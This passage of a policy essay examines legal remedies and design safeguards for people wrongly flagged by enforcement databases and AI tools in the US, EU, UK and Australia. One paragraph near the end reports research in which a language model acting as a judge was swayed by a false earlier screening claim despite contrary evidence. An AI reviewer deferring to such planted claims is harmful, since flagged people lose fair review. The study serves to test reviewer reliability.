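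Other parts of the act apply to federal records in general. A person can ask to see her record and have it corrected, and the agency must acknowledge a request for correction within ten working days. If it refuses, she can demand an internal review, which normally takes up to 30 working days, and then go to court. If it agrees, it must tell other agencies to which it disclosed the record, provided it kept an account of the disclosure. Telling them would be a good way to stop errors from spreading, but exemptions weaken this protection. An agency whose main work is enforcing criminal law can exempt its files from most of the act, and other agencies can exempt investigative files from the rights of access and correction. A person who loses a benefit or right because of material in those investigative files can still obtain the material, unless it would reveal a confidential source.

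Damages are harder to get. A person must show that a wrong record led to a decision against her and that the agency acted intentionally or willfully. Carelessness is not enough, and most of the errors in these cases look careless.

### Who may sue over a wrong record

A person who has found an error may not yet be able to sue over it. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, used to warn lenders when a customer's name appeared on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. Its software compared only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer saw such a warning and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar misleading alerts.

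In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 of the flagged people claim damages because TransUnion had sent their alerts to other businesses. The remaining 6,332 could not, because the company had kept their alerts in its own files during the period at issue. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* records a five-to-four vote. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that breaking a duty Congress had created for each person's benefit should be enough of an injury to sue.

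The injury rule from the case against TransUnion, a private company, also applies to federal lawsuits against the government. A citizen whose file wrongly lists her as deportable may therefore have no claim for money until somebody uses the file. It is unclear whether copying the entry into another agency's database counts as use. She can still ask a court to order a correction if the risk of harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", in the ruling's words as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*. Her position would be similar to that of the naturalized voter in the Supreme Court's 2026 order on SAVE, who had standing because she would probably have to supply extra proof.

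The distinction makes sense for a credit bureau, whose unused file may never hurt anyone, but it suits an enforcement database less well because the first use of the record may be an arrest.

### The White House rules on government AI

Federal agencies have separate duties when they use AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) ordered them to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The memo presumes that biometric identification in policing, one-to-many searches in public places, immigration risk assessments and benefit fraud detection are high-impact.

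Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor the results. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. Agencies must also train the staff who use the tool and provide suitable human oversight. They must give affected people access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". The memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to comply or stop using the tool.

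A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the requirements of Vought's memo by adding a human reviewer. The memo excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which probably exempts SAVE and E-Verify. Its safeguards also don't apply to national security systems, intelligence agencies or small, time-limited pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written risk assessment, and must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The memo gives the public no rights, so a person flagged by a tool that an agency never tested cannot sue under it.

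Agencies have complied unevenly. Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies about the April deadline, and several did not respond. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in every safeguard field for its 90 high-impact tools in use. The Department of Energy had reclassified two tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact tools. The Small Business Administration had declared no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general told it to classify its uses better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

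The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline. FedScoop reported that the department first listed Mobile Fortify in its January inventory, eight months after agents began using the app. The department published no update until July, so until then outsiders could not tell whether its tools met the rules.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the July version filled in most of the missing fields for the department's more than 50 high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its safeguard entries. ICE moved a licence-plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the exempt pilot stage. For an airport screening tool, the department wrote that an appeal process was not applicable. ICE also retired its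 "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants' likelihood of absconding from one to five. The rules may have prompted this, or ICE may have found the score useless.

A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so on paper the budget office's conditions still apply. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal standards of openness.

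### Europe's rule on automated decisions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most public bodies, including benefit and immigration offices. It requires them to keep personal data accurate, correct errors on request and pass corrections on to anyone who received the wrong data, unless passing them on is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Article 22 also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

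Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for contracts, for consent and for decisions authorized by national or EU law. Under the first two, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When a law authorizes the decision, as it would for most state enforcement, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person. The regulation's preamble mentions the same rights but is not binding, so a flagged person's protection depends largely on what their own legislature wrote.

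Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, both in disputes over credit scores, have widened the article's reach. In the SCHUFA case (December 2023), a lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman could not find out how the score was calculated, because the lender did not know and the agency did not have to tell her.

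The head of SAVE's operator similarly defends it by saying that the states make each decision. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a European agency that issued flags might be responsible for them if the recipients nearly always followed them. The judgment concerned a probability score, though, and it is unclear whether the Court would treat a lookup result the same way.

The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit profile. In February 2025 the Court ruled against the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, holding that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how it had used her data to reach the result. The agency could not meet this duty with a complex formula, but it might do so by explaining how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed that the explanation would expose trade secrets,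 it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh secrecy against her right to an explanation.

That kind of explanation would help someone who knows her record contains an error, but it may not reveal the error to someone who is unaware of it, as Huang and Grote's mortgage example showed.

### When an official only signs

The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves unclear whether a decision falls outside the rule when a person merely signs off on it. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi warned that the wording might let even nominal human involvement defeat the right. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé replied the same year that a person who adds nothing to the outcome should not count as human involvement. European regulators have taken the second view. Their guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change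 the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Courts have disagreed, on the same facts, about how much human involvement is enough. Austria's employment service planned to use software to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work and sort them into three groups, each receiving a different amount of help. The data protection authority banned it in 2020. A federal court lifted the ban that December because counsellors would make the final decisions. Three years later, after SCHUFA, Austria's highest administrative court set that ruling aside, holding that the question was how far the counsellors would let the score guide them. In the Netherlands, an Amsterdam court found in 2021 that Uber staff had been sufficiently involved when the company dismissed drivers for alleged fraud. The appeals court held in 2023 that the staff's part had been little more than symbolic.

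These rulings trend against token review, but a flagged person still has to show how little the official did, and only the office knows that. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out in 2021 that computers often sort people first and staff then examine only some of them, which makes it unclear when the sorting counts as a decision in its own right. A family that HMRC picked out for an enquiry would have been sorted in this way.

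### Police and passenger data

A separate EU directive, adopted in 2016, covers police and prosecutors. It also bans decisions that harm a person and are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorizes them and guarantees at least human intervention. National laws can restrict a person's access to police files if disclosure would harm an investigation. She can then ask the data protection regulator to check the file for her, and the regulator may tell her only that it has done so. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that she can challenge the regulator's answer in court, a kind of recourse that most people on the American watchlist lack.

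The strictest European ruling on flags concerns the screening of airline passengers, which has its own directive. In *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), the Court of Justice noted European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks proved to be wrongful matches when officers reviewed them. An officer who approved every match without looking would therefore have been wrong more than 80% of the time, compared with a known minimum of 21% for a Texas clerk.

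The judges let the system stand, with conditions. Governments must give reviewers clear, objective criteria, and a reviewer's finding must prevail over the automated result. The screening may not use self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human intervention. Officials do not have to reveal the criteria at the administrative stage, but the passenger must be able to understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, and so must she, unless state security is at stake.

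### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used by police, border and benefit authorities. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If legislators consider this two-person rule disproportionate, national or EU law can drop it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match does the most damage.

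Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision against her, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that a human made using the system's output, so she does not have to show that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Other laws can restrict this right too, and police or immigration authorities are likely to rely on these restrictions. Like the American memo, the act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

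| Rule | Covers a simple lookup? | Can an official's approval take a case outside it? |
|---|---|---|
| Due process (US) | Yes | No |
| Privacy Act matching provisions (US) | Yes, for federal benefits and personnel | No |
| White House memo (US) | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Yes | Yes, if the official's part is real |
| AI Act Article 86 (EU) | No | No |

Mobile Fortify's face search is the only one of the main systems in the earlier cases that clearly counts as AI. Laws that cover only AI would therefore miss most of the documented harm, and a government could avoid them by keeping its matching rules simple.

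Most of the act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems, including those for biometrics and migration (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and law enforcement (National Law Review). They will apply to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help many people before those rules apply. As adopted in 2024, the act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into compliance.

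### Britain and the Council of Europe

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions if the organization tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a token human review does not remove them. This resolves part of the European argument in the flagged person's favour, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if someone reconsiders the decision as soon as is practicable.

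HMRC's claim that staff approved each child benefit suspension could be challenged under this wording, because most of those staff had little to consider except the match. Immigrants face a further obstacle because the Home Office can refuse people access to their own data if disclosure would harm immigration control. Judges found in 2021 and again in 2023 that this exemption lacked proper safeguards, and ministers rewrote it each time.

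The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must give affected people an effective way to complain and enough information to contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed". The phrase "substantially informed" would cover many decisions that an official merely signs. But the convention exempts national security and lets each state decide how to carry out its duties.

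## Designing enforcement systems that people can contest

Most laws that protect flagged people do not cover a simple lookup, but an agency can build a fairer system without new legislation. Ines Duarte's county could have kept her on the voter roll just by opening her registration form. The seven cases suggest ten requirements.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Every record carries its source and date | Social Security entries listed naturalized Americans as foreigners years after their ceremonies |
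| "Not verified" is a different result from "not a citizen" | HMRC treated a missing return flight as emigration |
| Staff check a second, independent source before any letter or stop | Texas counties asked citizens for documents that the state's licensing agency already held |
| The notice names the record behind the flag | The TSA's reply gave Rahinah Ibrahim nothing to answer |
| No serious or irreversible action while a contest is open | HMRC stopped payments first and asked questions afterwards |
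| The state bears the burden of proof | Texas counties cancelled the registrations of voters who did not reply |
| A reviewer has the access, time and power to reject the flag | ICE's Pacific center issued detainers without interviewing anyone |
| Corrections go to every system that copied the error | Ibrahim's visa stayed revoked after officials took her off the No Fly List |
| Random audits include people who never contested | E-Verify's official error rate leaves out workers who never heard about their flags |
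| The office publishes its error rate and stops at a set level | HMRC expanded a scheme after a pilot in which 39% of suspensions proved wrong |

### Contestability by design

Legal scholars have argued since at least 2008 that designers must prepare for challenges before a decision is made, although many people, including most of the groups whose submissions *Conceptualising Contestability* analysed, think of contesting as an appeal afterwards. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron described a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had put hundreds of incorrect versions of the legal rules. She proposed that such software keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on its output.

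In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada argued for "contestability by design". *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, summarizes his view that people should be able to intervene while developers are building a system and after it has decided a case. Alfrink's group had already drawn up a framework of five system features and six development practices from a literature review. The features include explanations and a way to request human review, and the practices include monitoring after launch. The researchers acknowledge that the framework has not been validated and offers practitioners few examples. The ten requirements come from seven systems that went wrong, so an office could meet all ten and still fail in a way that none of the seven did.

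Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), compare contest procedures by whether they use precise rules or general standards, and by whether they guarantee only a process or also substantive rights. Precise rules suit enforcement better, because few flagged people have a lawyer to argue about what "timely" means. Under American credit card law, for example, a customer who disputes a charge in writing must get an acknowledgment within 30 days and an answer within two billing cycles, and the card company may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Card customers therefore had a firmer right to keep their money during a dispute than British families had to keep their child benefit.

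### What a record can prove

An entry that lists someone as a foreign national becomes less reliable with age, much more so than one that lists a citizen, because people often gain American citizenship and rarely lose it. Suppose that 4% of permanent residents naturalize each year and none tells the Social Security Administration. The chance that an entry is still right after t years is then 0.96^t, which falls to 50% after 17 years, the age of Ines's entry in 2026. The chance that Ines is a foreign national would be lower still, because she has also signed a form saying that she is a citizen. A county clerk can take the entry's age into account only if the entry comes with its date.

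The source of a database entry matters as much. If Kenyan officials had been able to see that a refugee entry was based on what a parent said at a food distribution camp, they would have had good reason to ask the local chief about the family.

A lookup should return one of three results: citizen, not a citizen, or not verified. An office should act against someone only if the result is "not a citizen", and the lookup should return that result only when there is positive evidence, such as a green card that the person renewed after registering to vote. If a record is missing or may be out of date, the result should be "not verified". Agencies that share these results should keep all three categories, because a system that accepts only yes or no would have to record "not verified" as one or the other.

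A second source helps only if it is wrong about different people. In Ines's county, 10,000 of the 50,000 naturalized citizens had stale Social Security entries. Suppose driver's licence records are also stale for a fifth of the 50,000. If the two errors are unrelated, a rule that requires both records to agree before flagging someone still wrongly flags 2,000 people. But if the same 10,000 people are out of date in both files, because neither agency hears about a naturalization unless the person reports it, the rule wrongly flags all 10,000. Passport and naturalization files are better second sources, because the government creates them when it accepts that someone is a citizen. In a street stop, fingerprints can confirm who someone is, but the agent still needs a document or another file to check that person's citizenship status.

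### Notice, and what happens while she answers

A notice to Ines might read: "A Social Security record from 2009 lists you as a foreign national. We found no passport in your name. If you are a citizen, send a copy of any document on the attached list, or ask us to look again. You can vote while we check." She would see the mistake at once. A woman born in Texas who had never dealt with the immigration authorities might also see the mistake if the software had matched her to someone else's record.

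The notice should identify the record without reproducing all of it. If the match is wrong or someone is using a stolen identity, a full copy would disclose one person's history to another. British border staff made a similar disclosure when they told a Russian woman about a Canadian's immigration record. Staff can show the rest of the record in person after checking the person's identity.

An agency's promise to pause enforcement during a review means little unless its software enforces the pause. An Australian woman with a brain injury was contesting a welfare debt, and the agency had noted on her record that collection should pause during the review, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Staff first told her legal service that the calls were probably a scam, then admitted that the agency's computer was making them and that nobody could override it. Filing a challenge should therefore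 change a field that the collection, cancellation or detention software has to check before it acts.

If the state bears the burden of proof, a person's failure to respond cannot decide a case on its own. The office can still ask the person for help, and sometimes it has to, because only a family knows for certain where it lives. A workable rule would count a failure to respond against someone only when the office has evidence beyond the database flag and good reason to think the notice reached her. If she is in custody, the rule must also set a deadline for the state to prove its case or release her.

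### Can officials catch the machine's mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for human review of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

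Green concludes from the research that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London thought a live face recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode risk scores that recommended release, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania did better, overriding many of an algorithm's errors. Green's larger objection is that a promise of oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to low-level staff. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their staff can oversee a tool, and to win public approval, before using it.

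Much of this research concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. No document can settle that question, so the reviewer can only weigh her own guess against the algorithm's. Citizenship is easier to check, because a clerk who finds a passport can confirm it without having to judge the algorithm.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias in three experiments published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But an official who defers equally to software and to colleagues will still approve wrongful flags.

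In their second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials more alert. If they are right, that alertness could fade. Such bias is a serious risk in status checks, because the people most often wrongly flagged are those who may strike an official as foreign.

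*'Just like I thought'* reports that, in a test of a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted recommendations that fitted their own professional judgment, and that adding explanations made no difference. Such officers would probably reject a flag that looked absurd but confirm one that matched a hunch.

Other experiments suggest that the reviewer's situation strongly affects how well they catch automated errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine had paid online workers to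 do tasks in which they had no stake, while studies of experts doing their real work found weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the American military academy, were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public.

This evidence is somewhat encouraging about trained staff who have time and a reason to care. It is much less encouraging about HMRC's temporary workers, or about immigration officers with 12 minutes per suspected voter, if the whistleblower's account is right.

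*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that people rely less on an AI's advice when they have to decide before seeing it, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A county could therefore mix the files of flagged voters with those of ordinary voters and ask the clerk to mark each voter as a citizen, a noncitizen or not verified, without telling her which ones the software had flagged. The passport and licence results should be on the same screen, so that she can check them without a separate search.

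The office should also test its reviewers with planted cases whose answers it knows, as airport security does when it projects fake weapons into X-ray images. If w is the share of flags that are wrong, r the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, and q the share of correct flags that she rejects by mistake, then

share of confirmed flags that are wrong = w(1 − r) / (w(1 − r) + (1 − w)(1 − q))

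In Texas, at least 21% of flags were wrong. At that error rate, if a reviewer catches half of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejects 5% of the correct ones, 12% of the flags she approves will still be wrong. If she catches only a tenth of the wrong flags, the figure is 20%, so her review makes almost no difference. An office that has never measured what share of wrong flags its reviewers catch does not know how much their review reduces errors.

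### Robodebt: winning appeals against an unchanged system

Even an excellent reviewer corrects only the cases that reach her. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how little such review can change. The Department of Human Services paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office gave it their annual earnings, which the scheme spread evenly across the year's fortnights.

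Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. She has declared everything and owes nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The plan was to apply this process to 866,857 possible cases, according to a passage of the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reprints.

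People who appealed their Robodebt debts could win. The New Daily (2023) reported that Terry Carney, who worked at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable. He held that averaging was not strong enough evidence of a debt, and that recipients did not have to produce payslips to disprove one. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten dates the first tribunal decisions questioning the method to 2016, three years before the scheme ended.

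The department did not appeal Carney's rulings, although he said it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. It kept averaging incomes. The royal commission found that the department had "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", The Canberra Times reported. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the public would have learned about them and the general problem they revealed.

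The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily. That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The branch had other work, but a few people could have sorted the rulings by the reason the department lost.

Each successful appeal helped one person but did not reduce F, the number of wrongful flags in the formula for people wrongly sanctioned. To fix this, when a tribunal finds a fault that affects other people, the office should have a fixed time, perhaps 28 days, either to challenge the ruling or to find everyone in the same position and correct their cases. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow. Such a register would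 have let journalists and lawyers see that the department kept losing for the same reason.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also examined why the ombudsman and the information commissioner had not stopped the scheme. Several of its recommendations would make it harder for officials to ignore important tribunal decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* warned that debt letters still gave little information about how a debt arose, and that some decisions to suspend payments remained automated.

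### Corrections, audits and a stopping point

Sending corrections to every recipient requires a log of who received the record and someone to make sure each recipient acts on the correction. A useful backup is to have each copy expire after, say, 90 days unless the receiving agency fetches it again, so that forgotten copies disappear. But correct warnings also expire if the connection to the source database fails, so an agency screening airline passengers might want to refresh its copies more often and set an alarm for failed refreshes.

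Audits have to include people who never complained. Maricopa County, Arizona, shows how much this can matter. SAVE flagged 137 registered voters there, 60 of whom had voted. The county attorney's office investigated all 60 and found that 52 (87%) were citizens, according to Declare. In Texas, 21% of flagged voters are known to be citizens. The 60 are not representative of flagged voters, because noncitizens whom a clerk registered by mistake probably vote less often than citizens do. But the office determined the status of everyone in the group, while Texas has not publicly settled the status of about 2,000 people.

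An office can estimate how many citizens are among the people who never answered its letters by investigating a random sample of them. Suppose it picks 200 of 2,000 such people, investigates each one fully, and finds 20 citizens. The best estimate is that 10% of the 2,000 are citizens, and the true share probably lies between 6% and 14%, or 120 to 280 people. The office should also sample people whom the system did not flag, to learn how many real cases the system misses.

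The error rate it publishes should be the share of adverse actions that were wrong, since a wrong flag that a clerk clears in five minutes does little harm. The level at which the system must stop depends on what the actions cost and achieve:

stop if w > B / (B + L)

Here w is the share of actions that are wrong, B is the benefit of one correct action, and L is the loss from one wrong action. If a legislature thinks wrongly cancelling a citizen's registration does nine times as much harm as correctly removing a noncitizen does good, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Nobody can measure B and L precisely, and people will disagree about them. But choosing a limit before the launch forces officials to state how bad they think a mistake is, and keeps them from quietly changing the limit when the results come in. HMRC's pilot would have failed any limit below 39%. Letting families keep their payments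 during the enquiry would have made L much smaller and so raised the limit, possibly enough for the pilot to pass.

A halt to an enforcement system also has to cover the flags it has already produced. After a judge cancelled the new version of SAVE in June 2026, states could keep investigating an estimated 24,000 voters it had flagged, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ruling that blocks use of SAVE system won’t help flagged voters* (2026).

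### The Texas run, redesigned

Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) quotes the current secretary of state, Robert Howden, as saying that the state is "taking great care with this data". Most of that care came after counties had written to voters. A run that met the ten requirements would do that work before any letters went out.

1. The state uploads the voter roll soon after an election, to leave as much time as possible before the next one.
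2. It records all 2,724 unconfirmed voters as "not verified" and sends no names to federal investigators.
3. It searches its driver's licence files and the passport data. This removes up to 578 people before anyone writes a letter, and leaves 2,146.
4. County clerks open the registration forms of the 2,146. Where a voter marked that she was not a citizen, as 14 people did in Denton County, the clerk looks for later evidence of naturalization before changing the result to "not a citizen".
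5. The others get a notice that names the record, by post and by any telephone number or email address on file.
6. A reviewer cancels a registration only on positive evidence. A voter who does not reply stays on the roll as "not verified".
7. The state investigates a random sample of the silent voters and publishes the result.

The 578 are the best case, because SAVE did not yet have the passport data that cleared most of them. A few of the others may have proved their citizenship only because a letter asked them to. But Texas could have learned that its check was weak by testing the first 100 flags against the licence files, which would probably have turned up enough citizens to make it wait.

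Some citizens would remain among the 2,146. The licensing agency has required proof of citizenship or lawful presence only since 2008, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), so older files may contain none. A newer file may still show the status a voter had before she naturalized. If she has never had a passport, every record the state can search may show her as a noncitizen.

The sixth step protects her. Suppose half of the citizens and nine in ten of the noncitizens who receive a letter do not answer it. The table shows the estimated results if counties cancelled everyone who did not answer.

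| Citizens among the 2,146 | Citizens cancelled | Noncitizens cancelled | Share of cancellations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54 | 1,835 | 3% |
| 10% | 107 | 1,738 | 6% |
| 30% | 322 | 1,352 | 19% |

These shares are guesses, and the audit in step seven would show which row is closest to the truth. In every row, the redesigned run leaves well over a thousand noncitizens on the roll. That is a real drawback, and people who care most about the roll's accuracy may think the number is too high. Those noncitizens would account for at most one registration in 8,400, and the state has referred only 117 people for possible noncitizen voting. Clerks could keep working through the silent group by asking the federal government to search for naturalization files, starting with people who have voted.

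The redesign would leave other problems unsolved. Texas could withhold its list from investigators, but the federal agency that runs SAVE refers flagged voters to them itself, and the state cannot withdraw those referrals. Correcting a voter's status in Texas would not change her Social Security record, so another state could flag her again if she moved there. The run would also miss noncitizens whom SAVE wrongly confirmed as citizens, unless the state sampled the other 18 million voters.

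### Cost, delay, fraud and secrecy

The staff cost of checking a second source for each flag appears small. If each check takes half an hour and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, Texas would have needed one person for about nine months. HMRC would have needed about seven people for a year to check the 23,794 claimants whose payments it stopped, in a programme that it expected to save £128 million in its first year. HMRC's main difficulty was finding experienced staff in time, but it could have slowed the rollout to match the staff it had.

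E-Verify cases would be more expensive to check because the system leaves about 650,000 workers a year without confirmation. Checking them all would take about 180 people and perhaps $20 million a year. If 40,000 of those workers are lawful, that is $500 for each lawful worker found, or $1,000 if the check finds only half of them. Either amount is much less than most people lose when they lose a job.

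Delay also costs money, because a family that has emigrated keeps collecting child benefit during the enquiry. Two more months of payments for one child come to about £235, or roughly £2.2 million across the 9,300 claimants whom HMRC found ineligible. HMRC can try to recover that money, which is small compared with the gross savings of £60 million. Waiting would have spared 14,400 eligible families a gap in their income.

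Waiting for a review before acting is harder to defend when the danger is violence or flight. In those cases the state can act first and have an independent official review the evidence within 48 hours, as the *Gonzalez* settlement requires for some detainers. The state should still bear the burden of proof at that review, because the emergency explains only why it could not wait.

Officials also worry that a generous system helps people who lie. If a notice names the record, a fraudster could learn which document to forge, and a "not verified" result could let people with false claims put off a decision. Both risks are real, but neither justifies treating an unproven flag as a finding. The office can verify documents with the body that issued them and review the oldest unverified cases first. The burden of proof does not require it to grant every new claim. It is reasonable to require an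 applicant for a Kenyan identity card to show that she qualifies, but officials who reject her because of a refugee record should have to decide, by a deadline and in writing, what that record proves.

The strongest objection to notifying people on watchlists is that a notice could warn a real suspect. An agency that cannot give notice has to rely more heavily on the other safeguards. Auditors with security clearance can still check the evidence behind a random sample of entries. Few people on a secret list can complain, so these audits are almost the only way to discover its errors. Entries can also expire unless an agent renews them with current evidence, a rule that would have removed many of the outdated FBI entries that the inspector general found in 2009.

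### What AI changes

A learned model can misjudge someone even when every fact in her file is right, so unlike Ines, she may have no wrong entry to point to. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish decisions that misjudge the underlying fact, such as whether a student cheated, from decisions that misjudge what the recorded data support. Proof about the underlying fact is the stronger ground for a reversal. Ines's naturalization certificate is such proof, but a woman whom a model rates as likely to abscond cannot prove what she will do next month, and if officials detain her, nobody will learn whether she would have absconded.

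Enforcement offices should therefore use a model's score only to choose which files to open, and should act only on factual claims that the person could disprove. A person cannot contest an accusation based only on their resemblance to other people. This rule would miss some guilty people who fit a pattern but have nothing wrong in their files.

An AI system can also write a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how the decision was made. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which is hopeful about machine-written explanations, warns that an agency could use them as justifications "designed to discourage appeals". It adds that officials' own explanations have the same weakness, and that their reasoning is just as hard to inspect. An audit trail like the one Citron proposed is a better safeguard than a well-written explanation, because the agency creates it before anyone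 complains.

As checks get cheaper, agencies will also flag more people. A model that wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000 would produce about 1,800 wrongful flags in one run over Texas's 18 million voters. If the state ran it every month on fresh data and the errors fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag 21,600 people a year, with the same number of clerks to review them. An office could limit its flags to the number of cases its reviewers can check properly.

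If language models review enforcement flags, they may repeat a mistaken flag even with the contrary evidence in front of them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested a model acting as a judge that could inspect the evidence, and found that a false claim from an earlier screening could still change its verdict. An enforcement flag is the same kind of claim, so it could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. Telling the model to ignore earlier results has a drawback, because the paper also found that suppressing the influence of such claims could remove helpful corrections. Hiding the flag from the model at first, as with a human clerk, seems worth trying, and *Trusting the Tool* tests a version of this with models that look for security holes in software.

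AI may do the most good by helping flagged people contest decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that a system could tell people without lawyers what evidence would strengthen their case, what the deadlines are and which steps to take. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) cites a 2025 Guardian report of an AI tool built to fight automated health insurance denials. In the example of 1,000 wrongful flags, raising the share of notified people who contest from 60% to 80% would cut the number wrongly sanctioned from 568 to 424.

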